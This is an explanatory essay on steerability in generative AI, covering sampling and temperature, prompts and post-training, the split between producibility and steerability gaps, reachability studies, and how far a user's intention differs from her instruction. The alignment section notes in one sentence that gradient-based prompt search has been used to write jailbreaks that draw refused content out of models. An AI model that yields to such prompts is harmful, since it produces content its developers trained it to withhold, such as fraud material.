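# Steering generative AI toward what the user intends

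## Generative systems and the ways a person can direct them

Steerability is how well a person with a given goal can guide a generative system to an output that meets it. A generative system is a model that produces text, images, sound, computer code or actions by sampling, together with the interface people use to work with it. In *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023) contrast generative AI with discriminative AI, which tells existing things apart. For example, a discriminative model can label a photograph "lighthouse", while a generative model can produce a picture from that word. They add that the input to a generative model is also much more open-ended, which makes it harder to capture what the person wants.

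A designer is making a poster for a harbour festival with a text-to-image model, which turns a written description into a picture. She wants a white lighthouse with one red band, standing left of centre at dusk, its beam pointing out to sea, with empty sky at the top for the title. She types "poster of a lighthouse at dusk". The model produces a handsome picture, but the tower stands in the middle and its lamp sits where the title has to go. When she types a longer description, the model puts the tower on the left and adds a cottage beside it, which she never mentioned but rather likes. She can keep revising the description, ask for twenty versions and pick one, paint out the cottage, supply a rough sketch, or give up on the model and use a drawing program.

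### Sampling, seeds and temperature

A generative model is a probability distribution over outputs given an input, written $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the input and $y$ is a possible output. Given her first description, a huge number of pictures have some probability. Those with the tower in the middle may well have more than their share, since Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, found that image models pick up biases from their training photographs, such as a tendency to centre the subject. The system produces an output by sampling, which means it draws one $y$ at random, with likelier outputs drawn more often, so the same request can bring a different result each time. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, treat this variability as the distinguishing feature of the technology and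 ask whether an unexpected output is an error at all.

The randomness comes from a routine that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long series of numbers that look random. Many image models use these numbers as the noise from which they produce a picture. If the designer keeps the prompt, model, settings and seed fixed, she should get the same picture again. If she changes only the seed, the clouds will be arranged differently and the cottage may be missing. A seed lets her return to a picture she has already seen, but it is mostly not useful for steering toward a new one, because seeds that are close in number, such as 4071 and 4072, don't produce especially similar pictures. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) asked people to reproduce a given image by prompting, then repeated the experiment with people who could also choose the seed,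 and found no significant change in how well they did.

Language models sample in small steps. The model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score, turns the scores into probabilities, draws a token, adds it to the text and starts again, so that the probability of a whole text is a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Temperature, $T$, sets how closely the draw follows the scores. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, its probability is

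$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only three words could follow "The lighthouse stands on a", and the model scores "cliff" 2, "rock" 1 and "pier" 0. At a temperature of $T = 1$, the model writes "cliff" 67% of the time and "pier" 9%. At $T = 0.5$, "cliff" rises to 87% and "pier" falls below 2%, while at $T = 2$ they are at 51% and 19%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring word approaches 100%. Temperature controls how varied the output is but adds no information about the subject, so someone who lowers it gets a more typical sentence, which may not be the one she wants.

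At least one large developer has withdrawn the temperature setting from its recent models. From Claude Opus 4.7 on, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a request that sets temperature to anything but its default value returns an error, and the company recommends prompting instead. Some developers had set temperature to zero to get the same answer twice, but this did not guarantee identical outputs on earlier models either. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to leave temperature out. Besides prompting, developers still have an "effort" setting with five levels, which governs how much the model reasons before it answers. A line in the prompt such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually worked on Fable 5.1, but in Anthropic's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. In this case the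 company advises replacing the line with a lower effort setting.

### Prompts, base models and assistants

The text a designer types is called the prompt. Many products put a system prompt before it, which the designer may never see. In it, a developer gives standing instructions, such as to answer in French, keep to the subject of travel, or draw in the house style. OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the announcement of that language model, presented system prompts under the heading "Steerability" as a way for developers to set the model's style and task, instead of having one fixed ChatGPT style. System prompts did not control the model perfectly, and OpenAI conceded that they were also the easiest way to get the model past its limits.

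Models follow instructions because of how they are trained. A base model has gone through only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word of a document. Given the line "Write a slogan for a lighthouse poster", it may continue with a slogan, or with "Write a slogan for a bakery", because on a worksheet one such line follows another. Post-training comes next and is meant to make the model follow instructions and behave in chosen ways. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more probable. Post-training changes $p$ while the designer's $x$ stays the same.

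OpenAI says that a model's capabilities seem to come mainly from pretraining, while steering comes from post-training. Training on human feedback did not improve GPT-4's exam results and, without active effort, lowered them. Post-training also made the model's confidence in an answer a worse guide to whether the answer was right. This is a developer's summary of one model, and "comes from" is a little strong, since OpenAI acknowledges that the base model will answer questions after some prompt engineering, which means revising the prompt's wording until it has the desired effect. A few solved examples at the top of the prompt are often enough. Someone with patience and a feel for how documents usually continue can therefore steer a base model, but post-training lets a user do so with a plain request.

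The same plain request can still produce different results in different versions of a model. Anthropic warns developers that Opus 4.7 takes prompts more literally than Opus 4.6 did and does not extend an instruction from one item to another unless told to. A prompt that worked on the older model may need more words on the newer one.

An agent is a model running in a loop. It produces an action, such as a web search or a command to run a program, takes in the result as new input, and produces the next action, until the task is finished or somebody stops it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* page advertises Fable 5.2 for autonomous projects that last several days. A person directing such a project has far more chances to intervene than a designer waiting for a single picture, and more to lose by missing them.

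### Where a person can act

The notation $p(y \mid x)$ is a fairly good way to group the options. A person can change the input $x$, intervene while the model is generating the output $y$, choose or edit $y$ afterward, or change the model $p$.

Before generation, users usually direct a system with a prompt. It can include examples, such as three earlier festival posters, and in some systems a negative prompt, which lists things to leave out. Words often convey the user's intent poorly. A quick sketch can show exactly where the designer wants the tower, which is hard to specify with a phrase like "left of centre". Weisz and colleagues mention systems that take sketches and gestures as input, and others that take body movements captured on video. They also recommend that applications let users set generic parameters such as the seed and the number of outputs.

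During generation, the person works with a partial output. When a writer accepts a sentence, everything the model produces next depends on it. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as programmers type, lets them control whether it generates one line or several, a small feature that Chen and colleagues single out as considerate of how programmers work. A person can interrupt an agent, and the agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about generative AI, quotes the release notes of a tool in which a question to the user suspends the agent's turn. The question appears as a form in the chat and remains after a server restart, and the agent resumes work when the person answers. Developers can now send Claude Opus 5 new system messages in the middle of a conversation, which Opus 4.7 rejected, but they can no longer prefill the answers of recent Claude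 models by writing the first words for the model to continue.

Once the system produces an output, the person can select or edit. Selection (also called curation) means choosing among the system's proposed outputs. The person can edit by hand or by making a further request, and image tools often offer inpainting, where the user marks a region and the model regenerates only that part. The designer could mark the cottage and keep the tower. Preserving the rest of a picture during a requested edit has become a selling point. Willison reported that OpenAI promised "precise edits while keeping details intact" in a 2025 update of ChatGPT's image feature.

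Some people can hardly steer a generative system except by reacting to what it produces. In TidBITS's *Release Your Inner Art Director with Improved ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026), a writer with aphantasia, the inability to picture things in the mind, describes having trouble coming up with what an image should look like but no trouble criticising one already on the screen. For such a user, a prompt written in advance is the least effective way to steer, and steering starts with the first draft.

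Finally, a person can act on the model itself. Someone with access to its parameters can train it further, for instance on the designer's own earlier posters, or use activation steering, which alters the model's internal numerical states while it generates. *MidSteer* (2026) compares methods of this kind at several strengths. Most people who use a commercial product don't have this access, and not every user would benefit from having every control on this list. Chen and colleagues describe a balance in which too much control overwhelms people and too little leaves them unable to steer the output.

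### Hybrid systems

In a hybrid system, people and AI systems both contribute to the result, even if it is worse than what either would produce alone. "Hybrid intelligence" is a narrower term, which Ravera and Gena (2025), in *On the usability of generative AI*, describe as people and AI together reaching better results than before and improving through shared learning.

A novelist might write an opening paragraph and ask a language model for four continuations. She might then choose the third, delete its last sentence, and ask for four more. After a hundred rounds, the model would have written most of the words, and she would have approved all of them.

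Four friends might build a virtual harbour together with an AI that places objects on request. One asks for a lighthouse and another for fog. A third drags the lighthouse to the far end of the pier, and the AI then places new objects around it there. The resulting scene matches nobody's request, though each friend has shaped part of it.

An engineer who directs coding agents does most of her steering through the terms she sets beforehand. OpenAI's developer guide *GPT-5.5* advises engineers to be explicit about what code to reuse, what to delegate to subordinate agents, which tests to expect, what counts as acceptable, and when the agent should continue or ask for help. Sometimes the goal is close to a single number. The 2026 post *Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 made my overoptimized Rust code even more overoptimized* opens with the engineer's wish to bring benchmarks down from milliseconds to microseconds.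 Such a goal leaves almost everything about the code open, but timing the code shows whether the goal has been met, while the designer has no comparable test for her poster.

### How the word travelled

Jahanian and colleagues took the word "steerable" from image processing, where William Freeman and Edward Adelson described steerable filters, which can be turned to any orientation, in 1991. Jahanian's group studied generative adversarial networks, an older type of image model that turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into a picture $G(z)$. They looked for a direction $w$ such that the picture made from $z + \alpha w$ resembles the original picture after a simple edit, with $\alpha$ setting the amount. Moving along one such direction zooms in on a dog, but the zoom stops once the dog's face fills the frame. Moving along another turns red sports cars blue but leaves fire engines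 red, probably because nearly all the fire engines in the training photographs were red. The experiments did not involve users with goals of their own. The researchers chose the edits and used "steerability" to mean how much the model's pictures could be changed.

By 14 March 2023, companies that sell language models were using the term "steerability". OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4, which Willison (2023) quoted that day, said that six months of work had produced the company's best results so far in areas including steerability and factuality. On the same day, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) reported that early customers found its assistant more steerable, "so you can get your desired output with less effort". This tied steerability to the customer's effort, but Anthropic based the claim on what customers had told it and gave no measurement.

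Two years later, Vafa and colleagues gave the term a narrower meaning and a way to measure it. They ask how well a user with a specific goal can guide a model to it, and they object that common evaluations of image models measure the realism and variety of the output without considering what the user wanted. The designer's model may do very well on such evaluations. It can very likely produce a white tower left of centre at dusk, with the beam out to sea and clear sky above, but she still hasn't got that image from it for her poster.

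## Steerability: getting an output the model is able to produce

The designer's poster may fall short because the model can't make the picture she wants, or because it can but she can't get it to. She can't tell which from the result, since the lighthouse is in the wrong place either way. She needs a better model in the first case and a better way to direct the model in the second. Vafa and colleagues use a subtraction to tell the two cases apart.

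### The two gaps

Write $Y$ for the set of all possible outputs (here, every picture anyone could put on a poster) and $y$ for a single one. A model $m$ has a producible set $S_m \subseteq Y$, which contains all the outputs it is able to generate, whether or not a user can obtain them. The user's goal takes the form of a reward function $r$, which gives each output a number $r(y)$: the higher the number, the better the output suits her. For any set of outputs $A$, $r^*_A$ is the highest reward in that set, so $r^*_Y$ is the reward of the best conceivable poster and $r^*_{S_m}$ that of the best poster the model can produce. Finally, $h(m,r)$ is the output that a person with reward function $r$ actually ends up with after working with $m$. Her shortfall is then

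$$r^*_Y - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{r^*_Y - r^*_{S_m}}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

The term $r^*_{S_m}$ cancels, so the equation holds for any values. It is still useful because it can reverse a ranking. Suppose the best conceivable poster scores 10 and the designer is choosing between two models.

| | Best the model can produce | What she gets | Producibility gap | Steerability gap | Shortfall |
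|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Model B | 7 | 6.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The designer should use B because her result is a point and a half better than with A, even though A's best output is two points better than B's. If A's developers raise its best poster from 9 to 10 and she still gets a 5, she gains nothing, and the steerability gap in the equation grows from 4 to 5. The larger gap is correct, though it seems unfair to the developers, because the model can now produce a better poster that she isn't getting.

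All this holds for one user. A colleague who can get an 8.5 out of A should stay with A, and rating a model as a whole requires averaging over its users' reward functions. Neither gap alone is a good measure of a model. A model's producible set could contain everything anybody wants, and its users could still get dreadful results. A model that returns the same lighthouse poster whatever users type has a steerability gap of zero, because the only poster it can make is also the best it can make. The usual automatic scores for image models, such as the Inception Score and the Fréchet Inception Distance, concern only producibility.

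### Asking people to copy a picture

The steerability gap is hard to measure because $r$ is in the user's head and nobody can search all of $S_m$ for its best member. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by giving the user a goal. They have the model generate a picture $g$, show it to a person, and ask her to reproduce it with the same model. Her reward function is $r(y) = -d(g, y)$, where $d$ is how different two pictures look to human judges. Because the model has already produced $g$, $g$ is in $S_m$, so the best achievable reward is 0 and there is no producibility gap. The steerability gap is therefore the entire remaining distance, $d(g, h(m,r))$.

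They ran this on ten text-to-image models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. The goal pictures came from captions drawn at random from a public dataset. The 277 participants, recruited online, worked on 554 goal pictures. They had five prompts for each picture and saw the result after every prompt. Other people then rated how satisfied they would be with each of the 2,770 attempts if they had wanted the goal picture. They rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. Of all the ratings, 27% were "very unsatisfied" and 10% were "very satisfied".

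Practice helped less than one would expect. Raters found the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first in 62% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no progress. The figure ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash, a model from Luma Labs.

Even that progress may owe a good deal to the number of tries, since the best of several attempts can beat the first by chance. To find out how much, the researchers took the first prompt for each of 100 goal pictures and asked GPT-4o, a language model, for four more detailed variations, without showing it the goal picture or the picture that the first prompt had produced. They generated an image from each variation and used DreamSim, a program that scores how alike two images look, to find the one closest to the goal. These rewrites achieved 52% of the improvement that people achieved between their first attempt and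 their best. With twenty rewrites instead of four, the figure was 87%.

Blind rewriting doesn't replace the user, because something with access to the goal must still pick the best picture. In the experiment, DreamSim did this. Asking for *more detailed* variations may also have helped for reasons other than luck, if longer prompts generally bring these models closer to richly captioned pictures. Still, about half of what people gained by rewriting was available without any knowledge of how the model had responded, so they gained little from seeing four intermediate results.

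Chance also affected the results because participants did not have the seed used to generate the goal image. Even someone who guessed the original caption word for word would normally have got a different image. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from the model's randomness and would remain however well people wrote their prompts. One could estimate that part by rerunning the original captions with new seeds and having the same raters judge the results.

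In the smaller study, five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each rewrote news headlines in a particular style. Then 62 people tried to get the same model to turn the original headline into the rewritten one, again in five attempts. They could not use words that appeared only in the rewritten headline, since otherwise they could have dictated it. Raters were very satisfied with about 17% of the results. The last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

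One participant's attempts show how this can happen. The original headline was about what James Gandolfini's son had learned. In the goal headline, the son was the "progeny" of a "'Sopranos' icon" and the subject of a critical analysis of his artistic evolution. The participant asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the first result was rather close, since it included "Artistic Evolution" and "Critical Examination". The participant then asked the model to highlight the artist's high-pitched voice, apparently thinking that "Sopranos" meant singers rather than the television series. "High Notes" appeared in the second headline and the next two. By the fifth attempt, after the participant had added several more instructions to the earlier ones, the headline no longer mentioned a critical analysis.

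These figures come from the March 2025 preprint. Vafa and colleagues published the final paper at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Its abstract still states that all the models perform poorly on steerability, but it gives no percentages for steerability and no longer calls the user study large-scale. All fifteen models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 60% may well be out of date for the models people use in 2026.

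### Is copying a fair test?

Hardly anyone uses an image model to reproduce an existing picture. The designer would accept many different posters, including some she hasn't thought of. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, a study of how people adjust their prompts, distinguishes steering tasks from creative ones. In steering tasks, the user has a clearly defined goal and can check the result against it, as with code that must solve a specific problem. In creative tasks, the goal is open-ended, and people get further by exploring and picking than by being precise. The copying benchmark covers only steering tasks, so we can learn little from it about people whose goals take shape as they work.

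For people who know what they want, the benchmark could overstate or understate how hard it is to get it. Copying a picture is stricter than most real work because every feature counts, even clouds that no client would care about. It is also easier because the goal stays on the screen, so nobody has to imagine or remember it, and because the model made the goal picture from an ordinary caption, whereas a designer may want something the model seldom produces. The study doesn't show which effect is larger, so the 60% is weak evidence of how often users are disappointed. The benchmark is more reliable for comparing two models, or two ways of steering one model, on the same task.

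Another objection is that the score reflects the user as much as the model. The participant who heard singing in "Sopranos" was steering toward the wrong headline, and no model could have corrected for that. Skill seems to matter as well. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) describes an experiment in which professional artists and laypeople wrote prompts either to copy a reference image or to produce one as different from it as possible, and, as the title suggests, the artists did better. Most of the ten image models also scored similarly. If models of quite different ages and sizes get similar scores, some of the score probably comes from what they had in common, which was the participants, the text box and the random seeds.

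The complaint is correct, but it weakens the benchmark less than it seems to. Steerability is a relation between a person and a system, and $h(m,r)$ already includes the person. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that two people with the same goal may end up with different outputs, and they treat $h$ as an aggregate. The benchmark would fail if the score depended on the user alone, but there is good evidence that it doesn't. When the researchers kept the same model and pool of recruits but let people choose among suggested images instead of rewriting their prompts, the average improvement more than doubled. *The Steerability of Generative Models*, Bentley's (2025) MIT thesis on the same work, describes steering mechanisms as tools that help users articulate their goals as well as achieve them. On that view, a badly worded prompt is partly a failure of the tool. A steerability score should come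 with a description of who did the steering, and the figures above are for casual participants who were paid about $13 an hour and had five tries.

### Reachable by a prompt that nobody would type

One can also leave people out altogether and ask whether *any* prompt would have worked. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with bringing a system into a desired state, calls a state reachable if some input leads to it. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied the idea to language models. Take a piece of text $x_0$, such as the beginning of a passage from Wikipedia, and put a prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens in front of it. At a temperature of zero, $u$ and $x_0$ together settle what the model writes next. The reachable set $R^k(x_0)$ contains every continuation that some such $u$ brings about. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a collection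 of texts and desired continuations if

$$\Pr\left[\,y \notin R^k(x_0)\,\right] \le \epsilon$$

or, in words, if a desired continuation $y$ is out of reach at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the time.

With prompts of up to ten tokens, the token that actually came next in the passage was reachable at least 97% of the time ($k = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.03$). The 75 tokens that the model already ranked most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time, and prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. The tests used small models (Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b) and steered only a single token, although the definitions cover texts of any length.

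Models appeared easy to control in 2023 and hard to steer in 2025 because the prompts came from different sources. Bhargava and colleagues used search algorithms to find theirs. The strongest algorithm uses the model's own gradients (numbers that indicate how the output would shift if a token changed) to propose swaps, tests the candidates, keeps the best and repeats. A user at a text box has no access to gradients. The researchers also allowed the search to use meaningless strings. Ten tokens of gibberish might produce the designer's exact poster, but she will never type them. In terms of the two gaps, such a prompt puts a high-scoring output into $S_m$ but does not improve $h(m,r)$.

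*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies dialogues, which are closer to ordinary use. In its example, a user asks for a string of five characters and the model answers "A string", which has eight. When the user points this out, the model answers "Cake", which has four, and after another correction, "Cakes". The paper asks which values of a measurable property, such as length, a conversation can reach from a given opening, and then which values it can reach from nearly every opening. It calls the system controllable only in the second sense.

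They estimate this by sampling, and ignore any value that turns up with a probability below some threshold $p$. If a value has a probability of at least $p$, the chance of missing it in $m$ sampled conversations is at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ possible values, the chance of missing at least one such value is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this no higher than an acceptable risk $\delta$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

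and they also require at least $N$ samples. For ten possible lengths, $p = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula calls for 51 conversations. If no five-character string has appeared by then, one can be 95% confident that the chance of getting one is below 10%.

The threshold changes what "reachable" means. Bhargava and colleagues count a length as reachable even if only one unusual prompt produces it, while Cheng and colleagues count it only if such prompts are fairly common among the sampled inputs. If those inputs resemble what people type, the measure is close to steerability. It still differs because it leaves aside how to choose an input, and a person with a goal does not choose at random. Cheng and colleagues found language models and image models "seldom controllable on simple tasks", with results that depended heavily on the model and the task.

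Prompts sometimes fail to get an output that the model can produce by other means. Rodriguez et al. (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, found that as an image model's training data gets worse, prompting for a concept quickly stops working, while directly changing the model's internal representation often still produces it. For language models, *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* proves, under assumptions it describes as practical, that activation steering puts a model into internal states that almost surely no prompt can reproduce. Different states can lead to the same sentence, however, so a prompt may still be able to produce the same text. Even so, getting a model to do something by altering its internals does not show that a user could get the same result by prompting.

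### Alignment, capability and instruction following

Bhargava and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had used the same kind of prompt-search algorithm to write jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak closes a steerability gap for the person who wants that content.

Alignment concerns whether a system acts on goals and values that people can endorse, and it can conflict with steerability. If a fraudster asks for a convincing fake letter from a bank, a perfectly steerable model writes it at the first request, but a well-aligned model refuses. Since the aligned model is able to write the letter, the fraudster faces a large steerability gap, which the developers created on purpose. Averaging over "the reward functions that people bring" therefore requires deciding whose goals to count. A low average could mean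 that a model handles legitimate requests poorly, or that it refuses requests it should refuse.

Capability is what a model can do when someone uses it as well as possible. Steerability and capability can change separately. According to OpenAI, post-training improved GPT-4's steerability far more than its capability.

People often confuse steerability with instruction following, which is whether the output complies with the words of the prompt. Suppose the festival has always framed its posters with a border of interlaced rope, and the designer asks for "a border of interlaced rope". The model draws one with the wrong knots. It has followed the instruction, but she still can't get the old pattern because she can't describe it in words. Vafa and colleagues used pictures of geometric tiles in one experiment because they are similarly hard to describe. A user can also get what she wants from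 a model that doesn't follow her instructions. If the model ignores the designer's request to leave out the cottage, she can generate twenty versions and may find one that happens not to have it.

When someone steers an image model with text, the prompt may describe the goal poorly, or the model may not produce what the prompt describes. Vafa and colleagues tried to find out how often the second happens by asking raters whether a participant's prompt better described the goal picture or the picture it had produced. For first prompts, raters chose the goal picture 54% of the time, which Vafa and colleagues take as a sign that the models often don't produce what a prompt describes. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because raters would presumably split about evenly if both pictures fitted a prompt equally well, and the standard error was seven percentage points. By the fifth prompt, raters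 chose the goal picture 62% of the time, with a standard error of six points, which is better evidence that the participants had described the goal and the models had failed to draw it.

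## What counts as the user's intention

The researchers set the goal for the people who had to copy a picture or a headline, but outside an experiment the user has her own goal. It may differ from what she typed, what she would want if she knew more, and what would be good for her. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes these to ask which of them an AI system ought to follow.

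### One request, four toasts

An instruction is what the user tells the system to do, and her intention is what she means by it. Her informed preference is what she would want if she were rational and had the relevant information. Her interest is what is objectively best for her. Gabriel's list also includes revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do, and moral values.

Suppose the designer has to speak at a party for Taylor, who is retiring after thirty years of running the harbour festival. She asks a language model for "a toast that will have the whole room in tears". She doesn't know that the festival committee has forced Taylor out. If she did, she would want to denounce the committee in front of everyone, even though it is her best client and she can't pay her rent without it.

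| What the model writes | What it satisfies | What happens at the party |
|---|---|---|
| A harrowing account of the year Taylor's wife died | The instruction | Everyone cries, and Taylor stops speaking to her |
| Fond memories of thirty years, and good wishes for the golf course | The intention | People smile, and Taylor thinks she has sided with the committee |
| An attack on the committee | The informed preference | Nobody cries, and she loses her best client |
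| Two polite sentences wishing Taylor well | The interest | Nobody remembers it, and she keeps her friend and her client |

The model can write the harrowing toast from her words alone. The fond one also requires knowing that people who say "in tears" about a retirement party want the guests to be touched. Gabriel thinks that inferring what people mean in this way may take a complete model of human language and interaction, including the culture and institutions that give words their implied meaning. The attack on the committee requires a fact that she lacks and a guess at what she would do with it. She would also be making the attack knowingly, which illustrates Gabriel's point that well-informed people who reason soundly can still want things that harm them. The polite toast requires a view of what is good for her, and the model has to overrule her to write it.

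Steerability concerns what the user intends, rather than what she would prefer if she were better informed. A model that attacked the committee in the toast without being asked would baffle the designer, even if she later came to approve. It would be better for the model to tell her what the committee did. She could then ask for a different toast, and her informed preference would become an intention she could steer toward. The model could also warn her about the rent. Gabriel gives good reasons for not always following intentions, which can be irrational, misinformed or harmful. These are reasons to warn or refuse a user, but they don't change what she was trying to get.

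The designer's intention is also incomplete. Gabriel cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who sees intentions as part of larger plans that are typically partial and that people fill in as needed. When she asked for the toast, the designer hadn't considered whether it should mention golf.

### What a prompt leaves open

Even a user who has decided every detail will type only a few of them. Linguists treat underspecification, or saying less than would settle the matter, as a common feature of human language, according to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). If twenty yes-or-no features described a poster completely, there would be $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible posters. A prompt that settled five of the features would still leave the model to choose among $2^{15}$, or 32,768. Real posters have far more than twenty features, and the model must settle every one that the prompt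 doesn't. If it draws a lighthouse, for example, it has to choose a height even when the user hasn't given one.

The model usually fills in what a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested this with 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. The researchers put different subsets of the requirements into prompts and checked the outputs for both the stated and the unstated ones. The models could often guess an unstated requirement, but not consistently, and their results on unstated requirements were more likely than those on stated ones to get worse when a developer updated the model. Stating every requirement in one prompt lowered performance because the models had trouble with long, complex instructions. Newer models may cope with longer lists.

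The system can also ask what the user wants. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), a benchmark for this skill, separates the task a user wants done from the details needed to do it. If the task is to recommend a restaurant, the details include the city, the budget and the cuisine. Some of its test requests keep every detail but hide the task, for instance by changing "translate" to "process". Asking works well here because the user knows whether she wanted a translation. It works less well for the height of the lighthouse, since she may have no opinion about that until she sees a result.

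In that case, offering alternatives helps. Weisz and colleagues recommend generating several outputs, which makes it more likely that one fits the user's need. The best response depends on what the user knows and how much harm a wrong guess would do. She can correct a squat lighthouse with one more prompt, but an agent that guesses the wrong travel dates may have bought the tickets before she notices.

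### The gulf of envisioning

Much of the difficulty arises before the user types anything. Designers of ordinary software have long worked with two "gulfs": users may not know how to make a system do what they want, and may not be able to interpret what it has done. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) adds a third for language models, the gulf of envisioning, which is the distance between a user's initial intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it.

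They divide the gulf into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing what to ask for, meaning a procedure the model could carry out. A request to cut two pages to one leaves many choices about what to keep unstated. Someone writing the summary herself makes these choices as she goes, but to delegate it she has to make them in advance, which people are bad at even for tasks they do well. For example, explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich is surprisingly hard without making one.

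The instruction gap is not knowing how to ask. The designer may know exactly how she wants the toast to sound but not whether to type "heartfelt" or "act as a best friend", and a small change in wording can produce a very different toast. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect. Because she has skipped the planning she would have done to write the toast herself, she has little to compare the draft with. She will find it hard to say whether the model could do better, let alone how.

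Trying again may not solve all this. Subramonyam and colleagues warn that people tend to fixate on the first proposal they see and make small repairs to it, so they never look at very different ones. They expect this to be worst for users with the least developed intentions. Their paper is theoretical. It draws on cognitive psychology and an analysis of three interfaces, and it doesn't measure how wide the gulf is. The instruction gap has probably narrowed since 2023, because a better model can make up for clumsy wording, but that alone doesn't give the user a clearer idea of what she wants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the gulf as a core design challenge and calls for both interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand users better.

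### Training a model to help users find a goal

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts with a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft feels wrong, so she suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The model asks what type, and she can't say. She finds an emotional draft "too much" and a toned-down one "too distant". She realises only after several more turns that she wants an essay that is emotionally restrained but still personally revealing.

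Let $I_t$ be the set of requirements that the user has formed by turn $t$, and $R(I_t)$ the refinements that she has not thought of but would adopt if the model brought them up. Then

$$I_{t+1} = I_t \cup \{\, i \in R(I_t) : \text{the model's answer at turn } t \text{ brings up } i \,\}$$

The user can ask only for what is already in $I_t$. Someone who wants a poem about a pet, with no particular kind in mind, can't answer "what kind of pet?", but she may realize she wants a cat when she reads a draft with one in it.

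Kim and colleagues turned this into simulated users, each a language model with a hidden tree of requirements, about 27 on average, running from general to specific. They trained two small models, rewarding them for each requirement they uncovered and penalising long answers. In creative writing, Qwen3-8B at first uncovered 35% of the requirements that some but not all of the tested models found. A prompt telling it to help users explore raised this to 39%, and training raised it to 45%. The same prompt made the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, worse, mainly because it asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. This result partly follows from the design, since the researchers built the users that way.

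They also tried the system on 75 people, who each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of three versions of Qwen3-8B. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with the prompt. If there were 25 people in each group, which would fit these percentages, the difference between the trained version and the original was one person. Some participants felt that it "anticipated what I was thinking", while another complained that it deleted an idea it had been asked to adjust.

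The conversations are better evidence of what users intended. Only 4 of the 75 contained a genuine reversal, such as a request for free verse followed by a request for rhyme. The researchers checked only the likely cases that a language model had picked out, so they may have missed a few, but these users mostly added to their earlier requests.

### Can someone steer without a target?

A sceptic could reply that many of these people weren't steering, because steering requires a target and many users have none when they begin. Without a target, there is no difference between succeeding and merely getting a result. Chen and colleagues say that people don't always have clear intents that they could express in any form, and Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, note that many uses of generative AI have no single correct outcome.

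The argument assumes the target must exist at the start, but it might form during the exchange. Artists work this way without AI. Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study of fine artists who had to produce still-life drawings. Those who rearranged the objects, handled them and changed their viewpoint made work that experts judged more original and of higher quality. These artists still seem to have been in control of their drawings, even though they hadn't settled on a picture beforehand.

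But if a target counts no matter how late it forms, a user can accept the first output, say it is what she wanted, and never miss. The target has to form early enough to affect what she does next. Suppose the designer sees fog in the third version of her poster, decides to keep it, and spends five more rounds getting fog that doesn't hide the beam. She was steering toward a target in those five rounds but, on this reply alone, was only exploring in the first three.

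Standards for rejection can count as the user's intention in those earlier rounds, because rejecting an output is easier than describing the one you want. The essay writer couldn't name a tone, but she could tell that one draft was too emotional and the next too distant. In the notation used above for the steerability gap, she has a reward function $r$ and doesn't know which output maximises it, but she can tell that $r(y)$ is low when she sees $y$. The definition of the gap needs only $r$, so the sceptic's first premise is too strong, since steering requires a standard for judging outputs but that standard can be less exacting than a target.

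This reply is stronger the more the designer's standard rules out. Her choice has a great deal to do with how the poster looks if she would accept only one in a thousand of the model's posters, but little if she would be happy with nine out of ten. A user who has never thought about the task may have almost no standards, or may take them from the first draft. The sceptic is right about such a user, at least until she starts to object to something.

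### When the output changes what the user wants

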